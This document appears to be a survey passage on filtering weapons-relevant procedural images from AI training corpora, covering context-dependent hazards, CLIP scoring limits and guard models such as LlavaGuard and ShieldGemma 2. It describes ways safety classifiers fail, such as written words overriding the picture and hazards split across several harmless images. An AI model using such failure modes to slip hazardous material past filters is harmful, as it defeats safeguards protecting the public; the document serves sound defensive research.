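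Developers would also have to agree on what belongs on the list. Child sexual abuse images are illegal in most jurisdictions, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), but a hazardous technical diagram may be legal and useful to students. Mistakes could be hard to notice. Only about 2% of the hashes in GIFCT's database have feedback from members, although most of that feedback agrees with the listing. A social network can look at a match before deleting a post, but a developer with billions of images would probably delete matches automatically. One company's mistaken entry could therefore remove a useful diagram from everyone's training data.

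## When does a single picture carry the hazard, and when does the sequence or context?

Whether a photograph gives useful information about making a weapon can depend on where it appears. A photograph of ordinary glassware is harmless in a supplier's catalogue, but as step four of a described procedure it may show the reader how to put the parts together. Nudity, by contrast, is recognisable from the photograph alone, although the surrounding page may affect whether a moderator allows it.

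### One loaf of bread, four cases

Suppose that a developer wants to keep bread-making out of a model, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous procedure.

A single photograph of dough in a bowl doesn't show someone who has never baked what went into the dough, how long it has stood or what to do next.

A single labelled diagram can be enough to teach a procedure. For example, a reader could learn to plait a loaf from one drawing with numbered strands and arrows. A classifier that sees only that drawing could in principle recognise the instructions, as long as the numbers and arrows are still legible after software has shrunk the image.

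A series of six photographs might show how a heap of flour becomes a baked loaf. A viewer would learn little from any one of them, but together they show the order of the steps and how the dough should look at each stage. They still leave out quantities, times and the oven temperature.

When a photograph appears beside the recipe, the text supplies those missing details. The photograph shows what is hard to put into words, such as how sticky the dough should be.

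An experiment on everyday instructions gives some idea of how much pictures and text each contribute. In *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals*, Wu, Spangher and colleagues (2021) shuffled the steps of 100 recipes and 300 wikiHow articles, told participants the goal and asked them to restore the order. The table shows how often participants recovered the original order exactly.

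| What people saw | Recipes | wikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| Text only | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Both | 83.1% | 79.6% |

The longest sequences anyone had to sort had five steps, and a random guess would put those in the right order less than 1% of the time. So the pictures alone show much of the order, and a developer who removed only the text of a recipe would leave a good part of the procedure behind. But people already know roughly how cooking works, and they would probably do worse at ordering pictures of an unfamiliar laboratory technique.

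### The same pixels can need different labels

Suppose that the photograph of the dough appears in ten documents in the corpus:

| Where the photograph appears | Copies | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Step four of a bread recipe | 3 | Remove |
| Shop page for the bowl | 4 | Keep |
| News article on flour prices | 2 | Keep |
| Blog post about a new kitchen | 1 | Keep |

Suppose a dataset contains ten copies of a photograph, three of which are hazardous because of their context. A classifier that sees only the image has to give all ten the same score, so it either keeps the three hazardous copies or removes the seven harmless ones. Its accuracy on this photograph can't exceed 70%, and a larger model wouldn't help, because the information that distinguishes the copies isn't in the picture. In general, if a share *p* of an image's copies are hazardous, the maximum accuracy is *p* or 1 − *p*,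 whichever is larger.

In a real corpus the hazardous copies would presumably be much rarer. If they were one in a thousand, a classifier could be 99.9% accurate by keeping everything, but its recall would be zero. Removing everything would give full recall but only 0.1% precision. The ceiling therefore matters mainly because it limits how high a filter's recall and precision can be at the same time. It is higher when photographs taken for recipes look different from those taken for shops, since a classifier can learn the difference.

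Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built a test with 57 pairs of items that share an image and differ in one word of a question. For example, a picture of a railing at a cliff edge comes with a question about standing either "behind" or "beyond" the railing. An image-only classifier would give both items in a pair the same verdict and get exactly one right, so its accuracy would be 50%.

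Three VLMs that saw the image and the question got both items right in 43, 39 and 28 of the 57 pairs. Without the image, they got 23, 16 and 10. When they read a caption instead of the image, they did almost as well (42, 38 and 24). This suggests that a developer could sometimes describe the pictures in words and have a text model judge the whole page, provided the description mentions the detail that matters.

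### Models often fail to combine what they see and read

A model can misjudge an item even when it has all the context it needs. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of a real image and a written query, and had people label the image, the text and the combination separately. Models were right about 90% of the time when the image and the text were each clearly unsafe. Accuracy fell to 20–55% when each was safe alone but the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly on their own. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

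Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found something similar when they kept the question the same and edited a small part of the image, typically under 3% of its area, for example by turning a traffic light red. The three models classified 78 unsafe images as safe, but in 61 of these cases they correctly answered a direct question about the edited detail. Sharper images would not have helped much in those 61 cases, because the models had already detected the hazard.

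One possible remedy is to train on examples in which the context changes the label. For *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 53,101 image-question items, including 10,115 pairs in which the same question is labeled safe with one image and unsafe with another. For instance, a request for help planning an event looks harmless until it comes with a picture of a riot. The team made the pairs with an image editor, turning some safe images unsafe and some unsafe images safe, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the label. Three AI judges then voted on each item.

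A vision-language model rated the paired questions for safety on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. The average rating was 3.84 without an image, 4.26 with the harmless image and 2.51 with the hazardous one. In two older safety datasets, adding the image changed the average by only about 0.2, so a model could do well on them while making little use of the images.

Training on the new data raised the share of harmless replies from the small VLM Qwen2-VL-7B from 71.5% to 96.9%. But the best of the older datasets, used after the same initial fine-tuning, reached 95.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the pairs. The pairs more clearly improved the balance between safe replies and needless refusals. These tests measured how a chatbot replies, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would screen documents.

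*RuleSafe-VL*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), is closer to a filter's job because it tests whether models can apply moderation rules. The team broke public policies from platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban. They labelled 2,166 image-text cases involving nudity, dangerous behaviour or injury. Some cases deliberately lack information about the audience or purpose, which the test supplies later.

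| Task | Best of ten models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the rules affect each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Tell whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is known | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly in every context for the same case | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first four rows are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, and the last is a percentage of cases. The last row is closest to the example of the photograph of dough in ten documents, because the image and text stay the same while the audience or purpose changes. Even the best model got all the versions right in only about a third of cases.

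Safety training doesn't necessarily help a model judge what a picture is for, which a filter for hazardous procedures would often have to do. LlavaGuard, the guard model from the LLaVA clean-up, had the highest score of all on rules about visible content (83.7) but only 35.9 on rules about purpose.

### Hazards spread over several images

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested sets of images that are harmless individually but unsafe together. They made most of these sets by using an image generator to split a risky scene into separate pictures. Their test had 287 unsafe sets and 287 safe ones.

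| Model | Unsafe sets flagged | Safe sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four commercial moderation services | 10–30% | 3–17% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92% | 10% |

The commercial services accept only one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues merged each set into a single picture for them. Merging could save computation on a corpus, but it also lowered recall for stronger models, from 76% to 59% for GPT-5.4 and from 94% to 64% for Claude Opus 4.6.

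Models that look for connections between pictures also find some that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mistook pictures of hobbyists trading, which showed collectible tickets, cash and handwritten notes, for an illegal deal. MiShield's results are encouraging for such a small model, but it was trained on image sets made in the same way as the test sets. The sets also imply a story, such as a crime, rather than teach a technique, so it's unclear how well any of these models would recognise a set that teaches one.

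### How much to look at, and how much to remove

A developer has to choose how much material the classifier sees at once and how much to delete when it flags something, and the two amounts can differ.

| Unit | What a classifier can judge from it | Drawback of removing only this unit, or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Region of an image | A label, an arrow or a small object | The rest of the picture may still show the step |
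| Image | A complete diagram, slide or scanned page | The text and the other steps remain |
| Page | Text, captions and the order of the pictures | Harmless material on the page is lost |
| Clip | A short action, with any speech | The other steps remain |
| Whole video | The full procedure | One short step can cost half an hour of harmless footage |

Deleting a whole page or video because one image or clip was flagged wastes harmless data. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, a harmless page with four images has a 19% chance of deletion. At the same error rate per clip, a harmless video of 30 clips has a 79% chance. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Errors on the same page or video probably tend to occur together, which would make the losses smaller.

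Research on text suggests judging with plenty of context but removing very little. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing single tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute; after token removal, the figure was a seven-thousandth. For the same loss of medical ability, token removal also did less damage to the models' performance on biology, a neighbouring subject that the filtering was meant to preserve.

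Token filtering works better than document filtering because a few medical sentences can appear in an otherwise harmless document, and a document filter must either remove the whole document or keep those sentences. But the classifier needs the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

The visual equivalent would be to judge the whole page or recording, then blank out the arrows and labels in a diagram or cut one step from a video. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on images, and the gain might be smaller because the rest of a picture often reveals what is missing. Labelling regions by hand would also be expensive. On text, however, a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens, so coarse labels might be good enough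 for images too.

The best unit to judge also depends on what the model will see in training. Image-caption datasets such as LAION-5B separate the photograph of the dough from its recipe, so the natural unit is the image with its caption. For a corpus of whole pages, such as OmniCorpus, the natural unit is the page.

### Some single images are enough

Image-level filters are still useful because some images contain a whole procedure. Examples include the plaiting diagram, lecture slides, scanned manual pages, and infographics like those in OpenAI's biological test of its image generator.

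*RuleSafe-VL* gives a rough idea of how often an image is enough in ordinary moderation. Lu and colleagues recorded whether each case could be decided from the text alone, the image alone or both together. The image alone seemed sufficient in about 62% of cases. But in a third of those, adding the text showed that more information was needed, so a filter given only the image would have been overconfident. The share for technical procedures could be quite different, since nudity and injuries are much easier to recognise from a picture than the purpose of a piece of equipment.

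A developer could therefore use an image-level filter to find diagrams, slides and scanned pages from which a reader could learn a step without other context, and judge ordinary photographs together with the pages they appear on. If a text filter has already removed a recipe, it is simplest to remove its photographs too, even if an image classifier would pass them all.

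## How far does zero-shot CLIP scoring go on technical images?

The simplest image-level filter for finding diagrams, slides and manual pages compares each image with a written description. CLIP can score every image in a corpus against a phrase such as "instructions for assembling furniture", and the developer flags the highest-scoring images. This is called zero-shot classification because the developer supplies no labelled examples. It works well on everyday photographs but poorly on diagrams, and newer models have fixed only some of its weaknesses.

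### How CLIP scores a picture

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them together on images and captions from the web, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP. At each training step, the software embeds a large batch of images and captions and compares every image with every caption. It then adjusts the networks so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions.

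The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding *a* and a text embedding *b*, this is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice, even a picture and a caption that match well often score only about 0.3.

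To choose between several descriptions, software converts their cosines into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the cosines are s₁ to sₖ, the probability of description *i* is

pᵢ = e^(100sᵢ) / (e^(100s₁) + … + e^(100sₖ))

The factor of 100 turns small differences between cosines into large differences in probability.

Suppose that a developer wants to flag furniture instructions, and that the image is a page from the assembly leaflet for a bookcase. With invented cosines, the results might look like this:

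| Description | Cosine | Probability with three descriptions | Probability with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for assembling furniture | 0.27 | 84% | 26% |
| A photograph of a bookcase | 0.25 | 11% | 3% |
| A page of text | 0.24 | 4% | 1% |
| A technical drawing | 0.28 | not included | 70% |

Adding "a technical drawing" lowers the probability of instructions from 84% to 26%, although both descriptions are true. A filter with a threshold of 50% would now let the page through. Rewording a description can also change the result. If "furniture assembly leaflet" replaced the first of the three original descriptions and had a cosine of 0.25, the probability would fall from 84% to 42%.

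Real images show the same effect. The CLIP paper reports that accuracy on security-camera footage fell from 91.8% when the wrong descriptions were clearly wrong to 51.1% when one of them was nearly right.

A developer can avoid this competition between descriptions by setting a threshold on the cosine similarity itself, as the Stable Diffusion filter does. However, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know-Thy-Not* that some images have a fairly high similarity to every description, which causes false alarms. SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, learns to judge each image-text pair separately, so adding a description doesn't change the scores of the others, although rewording a description still changes its own score.

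### Why corpus builders use it

Zero-shot CLIP scoring is attractive mainly because it requires no labeled images, so developers don't have to collect hazardous images first. If the policy changes, they only have to write a new description.

CLIP embeddings are often already available. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2024) explains that LAION built its datasets by computing the cosine between the embeddings of each image and its caption, then dropping low-scoring pairs. NVIDIA's toolkit also computes CLIP embeddings before it runs the LAION NSFW detector. Once a corpus has embeddings, scoring each image against a new description takes only several hundred multiplications.

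On everyday photographs, a model can classify more accurately from descriptions than from labelled examples. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) tested Google's newer encoders on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of the smaller models chose the right category 78.2% of the time from descriptions alone, and 72.1% of the time from ten labelled photographs per category instead. A CLIP model of similar size scores 68.3% from descriptions.

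### Categories that look alike

CLIP has more trouble with fine distinctions. The CLIP paper reports that it did poorly at telling apart aircraft models and flower species, and at counting objects. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that two versions of OpenAI's CLIP averaged 18.5% and 20% on MMVP, a test of subtle visual differences.

A filter for hazardous procedures would have to make fine distinctions, because a hazardous laboratory step may use the same equipment as a harmless one. SigLIP 2's higher ImageNet score is evidence of some progress in making them, since ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds. But web captions name dog breeds far more often than they name steps in technical procedures, so the progress may not carry over.

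### Word order and negation

CLIP represents a whole description with a single embedding, which loses much of the information about how the words relate to each other. *Winoground* (2022) tests this with pairs of images whose captions contain the same words in a different order. People find the task trivial, but models do badly. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) reports that some items are difficult for other reasons, though models also did badly on the rest.

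*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated scenes of simple objects to rule out other explanations. Each item has two images and two captions, such as "a red sphere and a blue cylinder" and the same caption with the colours swapped. A model passes only if it matches both images and both captions correctly. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, according to *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). CLIP passed 1.4% of the items, and two sizes of SigLIP 2 passed 4.5% and 4.8%. A model can do worse than chance if it prefers the same caption for both images.

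The encoders capture more than these scores suggest. Miranda and colleagues also split each image into regions and each caption into phrases, matched every phrase with the most similar region, and averaged the similarities. This raised CLIP's score to 24.9% and the largest SigLIP 2 model's to 56.4% without further training. The SigLIP 2 model now passed 96% of the items with swapped colours but only 20% of those about quantities. However, every region needs its own embedding, so a corpus builder can't rely only on the embeddings already stored.

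Word order probably matters little to a coarse filter that only has to recognise a subject. Negation is a problem even for a coarse filter, because developers will often want to exclude something, as in "a kitchen scene with no people".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested CLIP on multiple-choice questions about photographs. On one set, CLIP got 82% right when the correct answer named something in the picture, but only 3% when it said something was missing from the picture. Larger CLIP models did no better overall, and neither did SigLIP. One reason may be that negation is rare in pretraining data, appearing in at most 0.7% of captions according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

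Kim and colleagues argue that more training of the usual kind won't solve this. In a simplified version of their argument, an image embedding records how much of each concept the picture contains, which can't be less than zero. Suppose one photograph shows a car, another shows a car and a traffic light, and the query is "a car but no traffic light". If the query's embedding gives a weight of 1 to cars and *w* to traffic lights, the two photographs score 1 and 1 + *w*. The first photograph, the correct match, scores higher only if *w* is negative. But training images with captions like this query contain no traffic lights, so *w* has no effect on their scores, and training doesn't push it below zero. When Kim and colleagues tried this query on SigLIP 2, all five top results contained a traffic light.

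Retraining has helped somewhat. In *HANCLIP* (2026), three retrained CLIP variants scored 36–41% on four-way questions about negation, where guessing gives 25%. Kim and colleagues got a much larger gain by computing one score for what should be in the picture and another for what shouldn't, then subtracting the second from the first. This raised CLIP's accuracy on a set of four-way questions from 24.4% to 79.5%.

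A developer could use the same method on stored embeddings, but only to exclude things that are visible in the picture. *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (Leong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models that answer in text. A language model uses a description to list what should and shouldn't be in the picture, and a separate vision model checks for each item. Combining the results with the vision-language model's own answer improved performance on tests including Alhamoud and colleagues' benchmark.

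### Diagrams and scientific figures

These tests all use ordinary photographs or simple rendered scenes. Two experiments on technical images are closer to what a hazard filter would do, although neither involves weapons-relevant procedures.

Kumar, Leutner and Kläui (2026), in *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents*, built a search system for a physics laboratory and tested it on 100 questions, each with one correct figure among 63,825 from the research literature. Three image encoders, including SigLIP 2, ranked the correct figure in the top ten for only 4–5% of the questions, compared with 92% for a text model that searched the captions.

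This is a hard test for the image encoders, because a figure often makes little sense without the measurement conditions in its caption, and finding one particular figure is harder than sorting figures by subject. The test may also favour caption search, since a language model wrote the questions and may have worked mainly from the captions. Ten figures picked at random would include the right one only about once in 6,400 questions, so the image embeddings contain some relevant information. But where technical figures have captions, a developer should score those as well.

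Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, looked at what CLIP picks up from a diagram. They generated diagrams in which arrows connect up to eight lettered points, placed at random so that the layout gave nothing away. They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings:

| Question about the diagram | Standard CLIP | CLIP after training on diagrams |
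|---|---|---|
| Does this letter appear? | 99.9% | 100% |
| Does an arrow connect these two letters? | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Which way does the arrow point? | 50.9% | 86.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question. Standard CLIP therefore captures the labels almost perfectly but the direction of the arrows hardly at all, and in a diagram of a procedure the arrows may show the order of the steps. The extra training used about 90,000 artificial diagrams with captions that listed every arrow, and its success suggests that the weakness comes largely from CLIP's training data. *Structure-aware Contrastive Learning for Diagram Understanding of Multimodal Models* (2025) also attributes the weakness to training that emphasizes general visual content.

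Some newer embedding models start from a full vision-language model. *Magic-MM-Embedding* (2026) finds that CLIP is much worse than these models at retrieval, and its own models also retrieve visual document pages well. The larger of its models has about 8 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion for the largest SigLIP 2 encoder. A developer switching to one of these models would also have to embed the whole corpus again.

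### Written words can outweigh the picture

A word in a photograph can influence CLIP's output more than the object next to it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". They tested whether 99 encoders matched each of 1,162 such pictures to the object or to the word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same pictures with the words covered up.

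This limit has shrunk. A widely used version of OpenAI's CLIP fell from 99% to 40%, but a SigLIP model fell only from 99% to 81%. Researchers are still working on repairs for CLIP, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) presents one.

Technical images are full of labels, so CLIP's sensitivity to written words can help a filter when the labels name the subject. It also causes false alarms. The cover of a baking course may contain the same words as a diagram of how to plait a loaf, even though the cover doesn't teach the technique.

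Filtering with CLIP can also pass the weakness on to a model trained on the filtered data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different selections from a large web collection. One trained on the unfiltered collection scored 89% on the sticky-note pictures, while one trained on the image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71%.

### How many labels does it take to do better?

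A linear probe uses the same image embeddings but replaces the description with labelled examples. It learns a weight for each number in the embedding, and its score is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

where *c* is a constant. In zero-shot scoring, the text embedding in effect supplies the weights, so the main difference is where the weights come from. A probe can learn to mark an image down for containing an unwanted concept, because its training examples can include harmless images that contain it.

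The CLIP paper measured how many labelled examples per category a probe needed to match zero-shot scoring. The median across its datasets was 5.4, but the mean was 20.8 because a few datasets needed far more, up to 184. For flower species, one example per category was enough to beat zero-shot scoring. With all available labels, probes beat it by 10–25 percentage points on most datasets. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) also finds that probes on two CLIP models were consistently more accurate than zero-shot scoring.

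Few web captions describe hazardous procedures precisely, so for CLIP they may be more like flower species than everyday objects. If so, a probe trained on a few dozen labeled examples could beat a text description. But the benchmarks behind these numbers have plenty of examples of every category. In a corpus where almost everything is harmless, a probe would also need many harmless lookalikes to learn from. It might transfer poorly to new data, as Qu and colleagues found with the small networks they trained on CLIP embeddings.

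More labels can't recover information that the embedding lacks. Terashita and colleagues trained linear probes on standard CLIP embeddings, and the probes did no better than guessing at the direction of arrows.

### A good ImageNet score doesn't make a good filter

ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide for developers choosing an encoder for a filter. In a study of filters that select good training data, Fang and colleagues used a range of CLIP models to filter the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs from the web. They then trained a new model on what each filter kept and tested the new models. The filters' ImageNet accuracy did not predict how good the resulting models were. One filter was as useful as OpenAI's CLIP even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower.

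The quality of a filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million good image-caption pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from the web. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but its usefulness for filtering dropped as soon as they added a small share of unfiltered data.

These filters selected for quality, not hazards, so the results may not apply directly. But ImageNet consists of photographs of everyday things, so it seems an even worse guide for choosing a filter for technical diagrams. A developer would learn more from comparing encoders on a few hundred labelled diagrams.

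## Can vision-language safety models apply a written weapons policy?

CLIP compares an image with one short description, whereas a guard model, which is a VLM fine-tuned for moderation, can take a whole written policy, including definitions and exceptions. In principle, a developer could define weapons-relevant procedures in writing and have a guard model check every image in a corpus against that definition. Existing guard models are good at applying the policies in their training data, but most apply new ones poorly. Their published weapons scores mainly measure whether a model recognises a weapon or detects that a chatbot's answer would help someone build one, so they are weak evidence of how well it can identify procedures.

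### From picture and policy to a score

A guard model takes an image, a policy and an instruction on how to format its answer. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design. For each category, its policy lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. The model returns a rating (safe or unsafe), the category that fits best, and a short reason.

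Suppose a developer wants to keep bread-making out of a model and writes a policy that bans images showing how to do a step in making bread, but allows images of finished loaves, bakeries or mixing bowls for sale. For a drawing of how to plait a loaf, a good guard model would return the label "unsafe", the bread-making category, and an explanation that the numbered strands and arrows teach the technique.

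LlavaGuard generates its rating before its reason, so the reason can't influence the rating. A developer screening a corpus could stop the model after the rating and save most of the computation.

A plain "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no threshold to adjust, but the model's probabilities provide one. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes anything. Google's ShieldGemma 2 has to begin its answer to "Does the image violate the above policy?" with "Yes" or "No", and in simplified form its score is

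score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, the score is 0.33. The full formula in *ShieldGemma 2* has two extra settings that make the scores more or less extreme.

Two guard models use the same ratio. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that answers any yes/no question about an image or text. *SingGuard* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, uses the ratio to check whether the model's first answer is confident enough to be final. If it isn't, the model goes through the policy rule by rule before answering again.

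A developer would have to choose the score threshold using images from the corpus itself because, as with other classifiers, the score is not the probability that an image is hazardous.

### What LlavaGuard learned

LlavaGuard is intended partly for checking datasets, and its policy, data and training code have been published. Its nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters.

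Helff and colleagues started with a research collection of morally charged photographs and added pictures from web searches until every category had at least 100. People labelled each image by category and severity. The final dataset has 5,466 samples, each pairing an image with a policy. About 3,200 samples use the standard policy. The test set contains 824 of the 5,466 samples.

Many of the others are "policy exceptions". The team made each one by taking an image that broke a rule, changing the policy to allow everything in that category, and changing the label from unsafe to safe. For instance, a picture of someone drinking beer is unsafe under the standard policy but safe under one that permits alcohol, so a model must use the policy to classify it correctly in both cases.

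The table shows results on the test images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe images that a model flags and the share of safe images that it passes. A model that gives every image the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
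| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| The 7-billion model before fine-tuning | 60.8% | 29.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 5,000 samples made a very large difference. The larger LlavaGuard model was right on 94% of clear cases and 88% of borderline ones. The smaller model is almost as accurate, which is encouraging for anyone with billions of images to check.

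The larger LlavaGuard handled about 89% of the policy exceptions correctly, as calculated from the combined scores that Helff and colleagues report. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 Vision got all of them right, but only because it calls nearly every image safe. All the exceptions relax a rule, so the test can't show whether a model would enforce a new prohibition, which is what a developer who adds a rule about weapons-relevant procedures needs it to do.

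### The ImageNet audit

Helff and colleagues also ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. It assigned 105,000 of them to one of the nine categories and rated about 20,000 as unsafe, or 1.5% of ImageNet. The category for weapons or substance abuse had about 36,000 images, partly because ImageNet has classes for rifles, assault rifles and tanks. LlavaGuard classified only 11,000 of these as violations.

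So the model was doing more than spotting guns. The team's dataset makes the same distinction. People rated its photograph of a soldier with a rifle as safe, and the machine-written explanation is that the setting looks like a checkpoint or patrol and nothing promotes violence. Q16, an older filter for upsetting or immoral images, had flagged over 40,000 ImageNet pictures. Helff and colleagues looked through them and found that Q16 failed to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

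The 11,000 violations include content unrelated to weapons, because the category also forbids promoting alcohol, tobacco and cannabis. A picture of a person with a bottle of alcohol, for example, is labeled unsafe in the dataset. The paper doesn't give separate totals for weapons and substances.

The audit shows that a guard model can screen a collection of over a million images, but it is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy. People who checked a sample of LlavaGuard's verdicts on ImageNet and several other datasets agreed with 88% of the ratings. That figure combines false alarms and misses, and nobody counted the violations among the images that passed.

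For procedures, the policy itself is a bigger problem, because it has no rule against detailed instructions for making a weapon. The "should not" part of the weapons rule covers only illegal weapons shown "with the intent to promote violence or harm", and a neutral assembly diagram shows no such intent. The rules on substances are closer to what a developer would need. They forbid content about producing illegal substances and allow educational material on manufacturing only if it is general and leaves out detailed instructions. The criminal planning rules similarly allow explanations of crimes unless they are detailed enough to serve as a "roadmap".

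### How other policies describe weapons

| Guard model | What it judges | Most relevant part of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | An image | Illegal weapons shown with intent to promote harm; production of illegal substances |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A conversation that includes an image | Responses that help create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons |
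| ShieldGemma 2 | An image | Content that facilitates real-world harm, such as building firearms and explosive devices |
| SafeVision | An image | A category for weapons and substance abuse |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has the best list of weapons. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, trained it on 13 hazard categories, including "indiscriminate weapons", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But every category describes chatbot responses. The model can judge either a user's request with its image or the chatbot's reply, and replies are much easier to judge. On Meta's internal test, recall was 92% for replies and 62% for requests. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, a request whose right answer depends on which object the user means.

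Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and combines the earlier text and image versions, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a paper on another guard model. It has not done well on images alone, with very low recall on Lv and colleagues' image sets.

ShieldGemma 2's wording comes closest to covering procedures, because it applies to images that facilitate harm and gives building weapons as an example. On Google's test of about 500 images for this policy, the model had 92% recall and 96% precision, which implies a false positive rate of about 9%. Two thirds of the test images were violations, so precision would be far lower on a training corpus, where violations are rarer.

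It is also unclear how many of the test images contained instructions. Google made them with an image generator, and the example prompt for "dangerous content" in *ShieldGemma 2* is for a pointillist painting of a gunman in a market. The paper lists images with overlaid text as outside the model's scope, which is a serious limitation for screening diagrams.

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that is meant to be flexible. The team trained it with six different questions and answers per image, because they found that a single kind of question made a model forget how to describe pictures and follow policies. It was 92.0% accurate on a test set drawn from web images and 91.3% accurate on a set the team collected and labelled by hand. GPT-4o scored 83.4% and 75.8% on the same sets. The first set is probably easier than real moderation, because the team kept a harmful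 image only if four VLMs all agreed on its category. The second set has 15 categories, but none for weapons.

### Why the scores conflict

The same model can look excellent in one test and useless in another.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Chatbot replies about indiscriminate weapons (Chi and colleagues) | F1 0.995 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Unsafe images of all kinds (Helff and colleagues) | Recall 0.56% |
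| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Pictures of weapons (*SingGuard*) | F1 0.0025 |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion | Its own test images (Helff and colleagues) | Recall 91.4% |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion | Google's "dangerous content" images (Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*) | Recall 47.2% |
| LlavaGuard | Pictures of weapons (*SingGuard*) | F1 0.92 |
| LlavaGuard, 34 billion | Pictures of weapons (Xu and colleagues) | Accuracy 0% |

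The difference in Llama Guard 3 Vision's results comes mostly from the task. In Meta's test, the model was given a chatbot's written reply, and Chi and colleagues report that it relies mainly on that text. Helff and colleagues used it to judge images, and it flagged about one in 180 unsafe images. Read literally, its policy doesn't cover these images, because a photograph isn't a response that helps someone do something. The F1 of 0.995 is therefore evidence that the model can recognise hazardous text, but not that it can recognise hazardous images.

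LlavaGuard's results on Google's images are more puzzling, because Google has published different figures for what seems to be the same test. The model card gives LlavaGuard a recall of 47.2% and a precision of 67.8%. The technical report gives two other results, depending on the policy text:

| Source and policy text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 67.8% | 47.2% |
| Technical report, LlavaGuard's own policy | 67.0% | 100% |
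| Technical report, Google's policy | 82.3% | 89.6% |

Neither document explains the discrepancy. For the other two policies, sex and violence, the model card repeats the technical report's figures for LlavaGuard's own policy, so the 47.2% may come from an earlier run or a mistake. The technical report's version also fits better with a second test, in which LlavaGuard, using its own policy, wrongly flagged 73% of the images that were harmless under Google's definition of danger.

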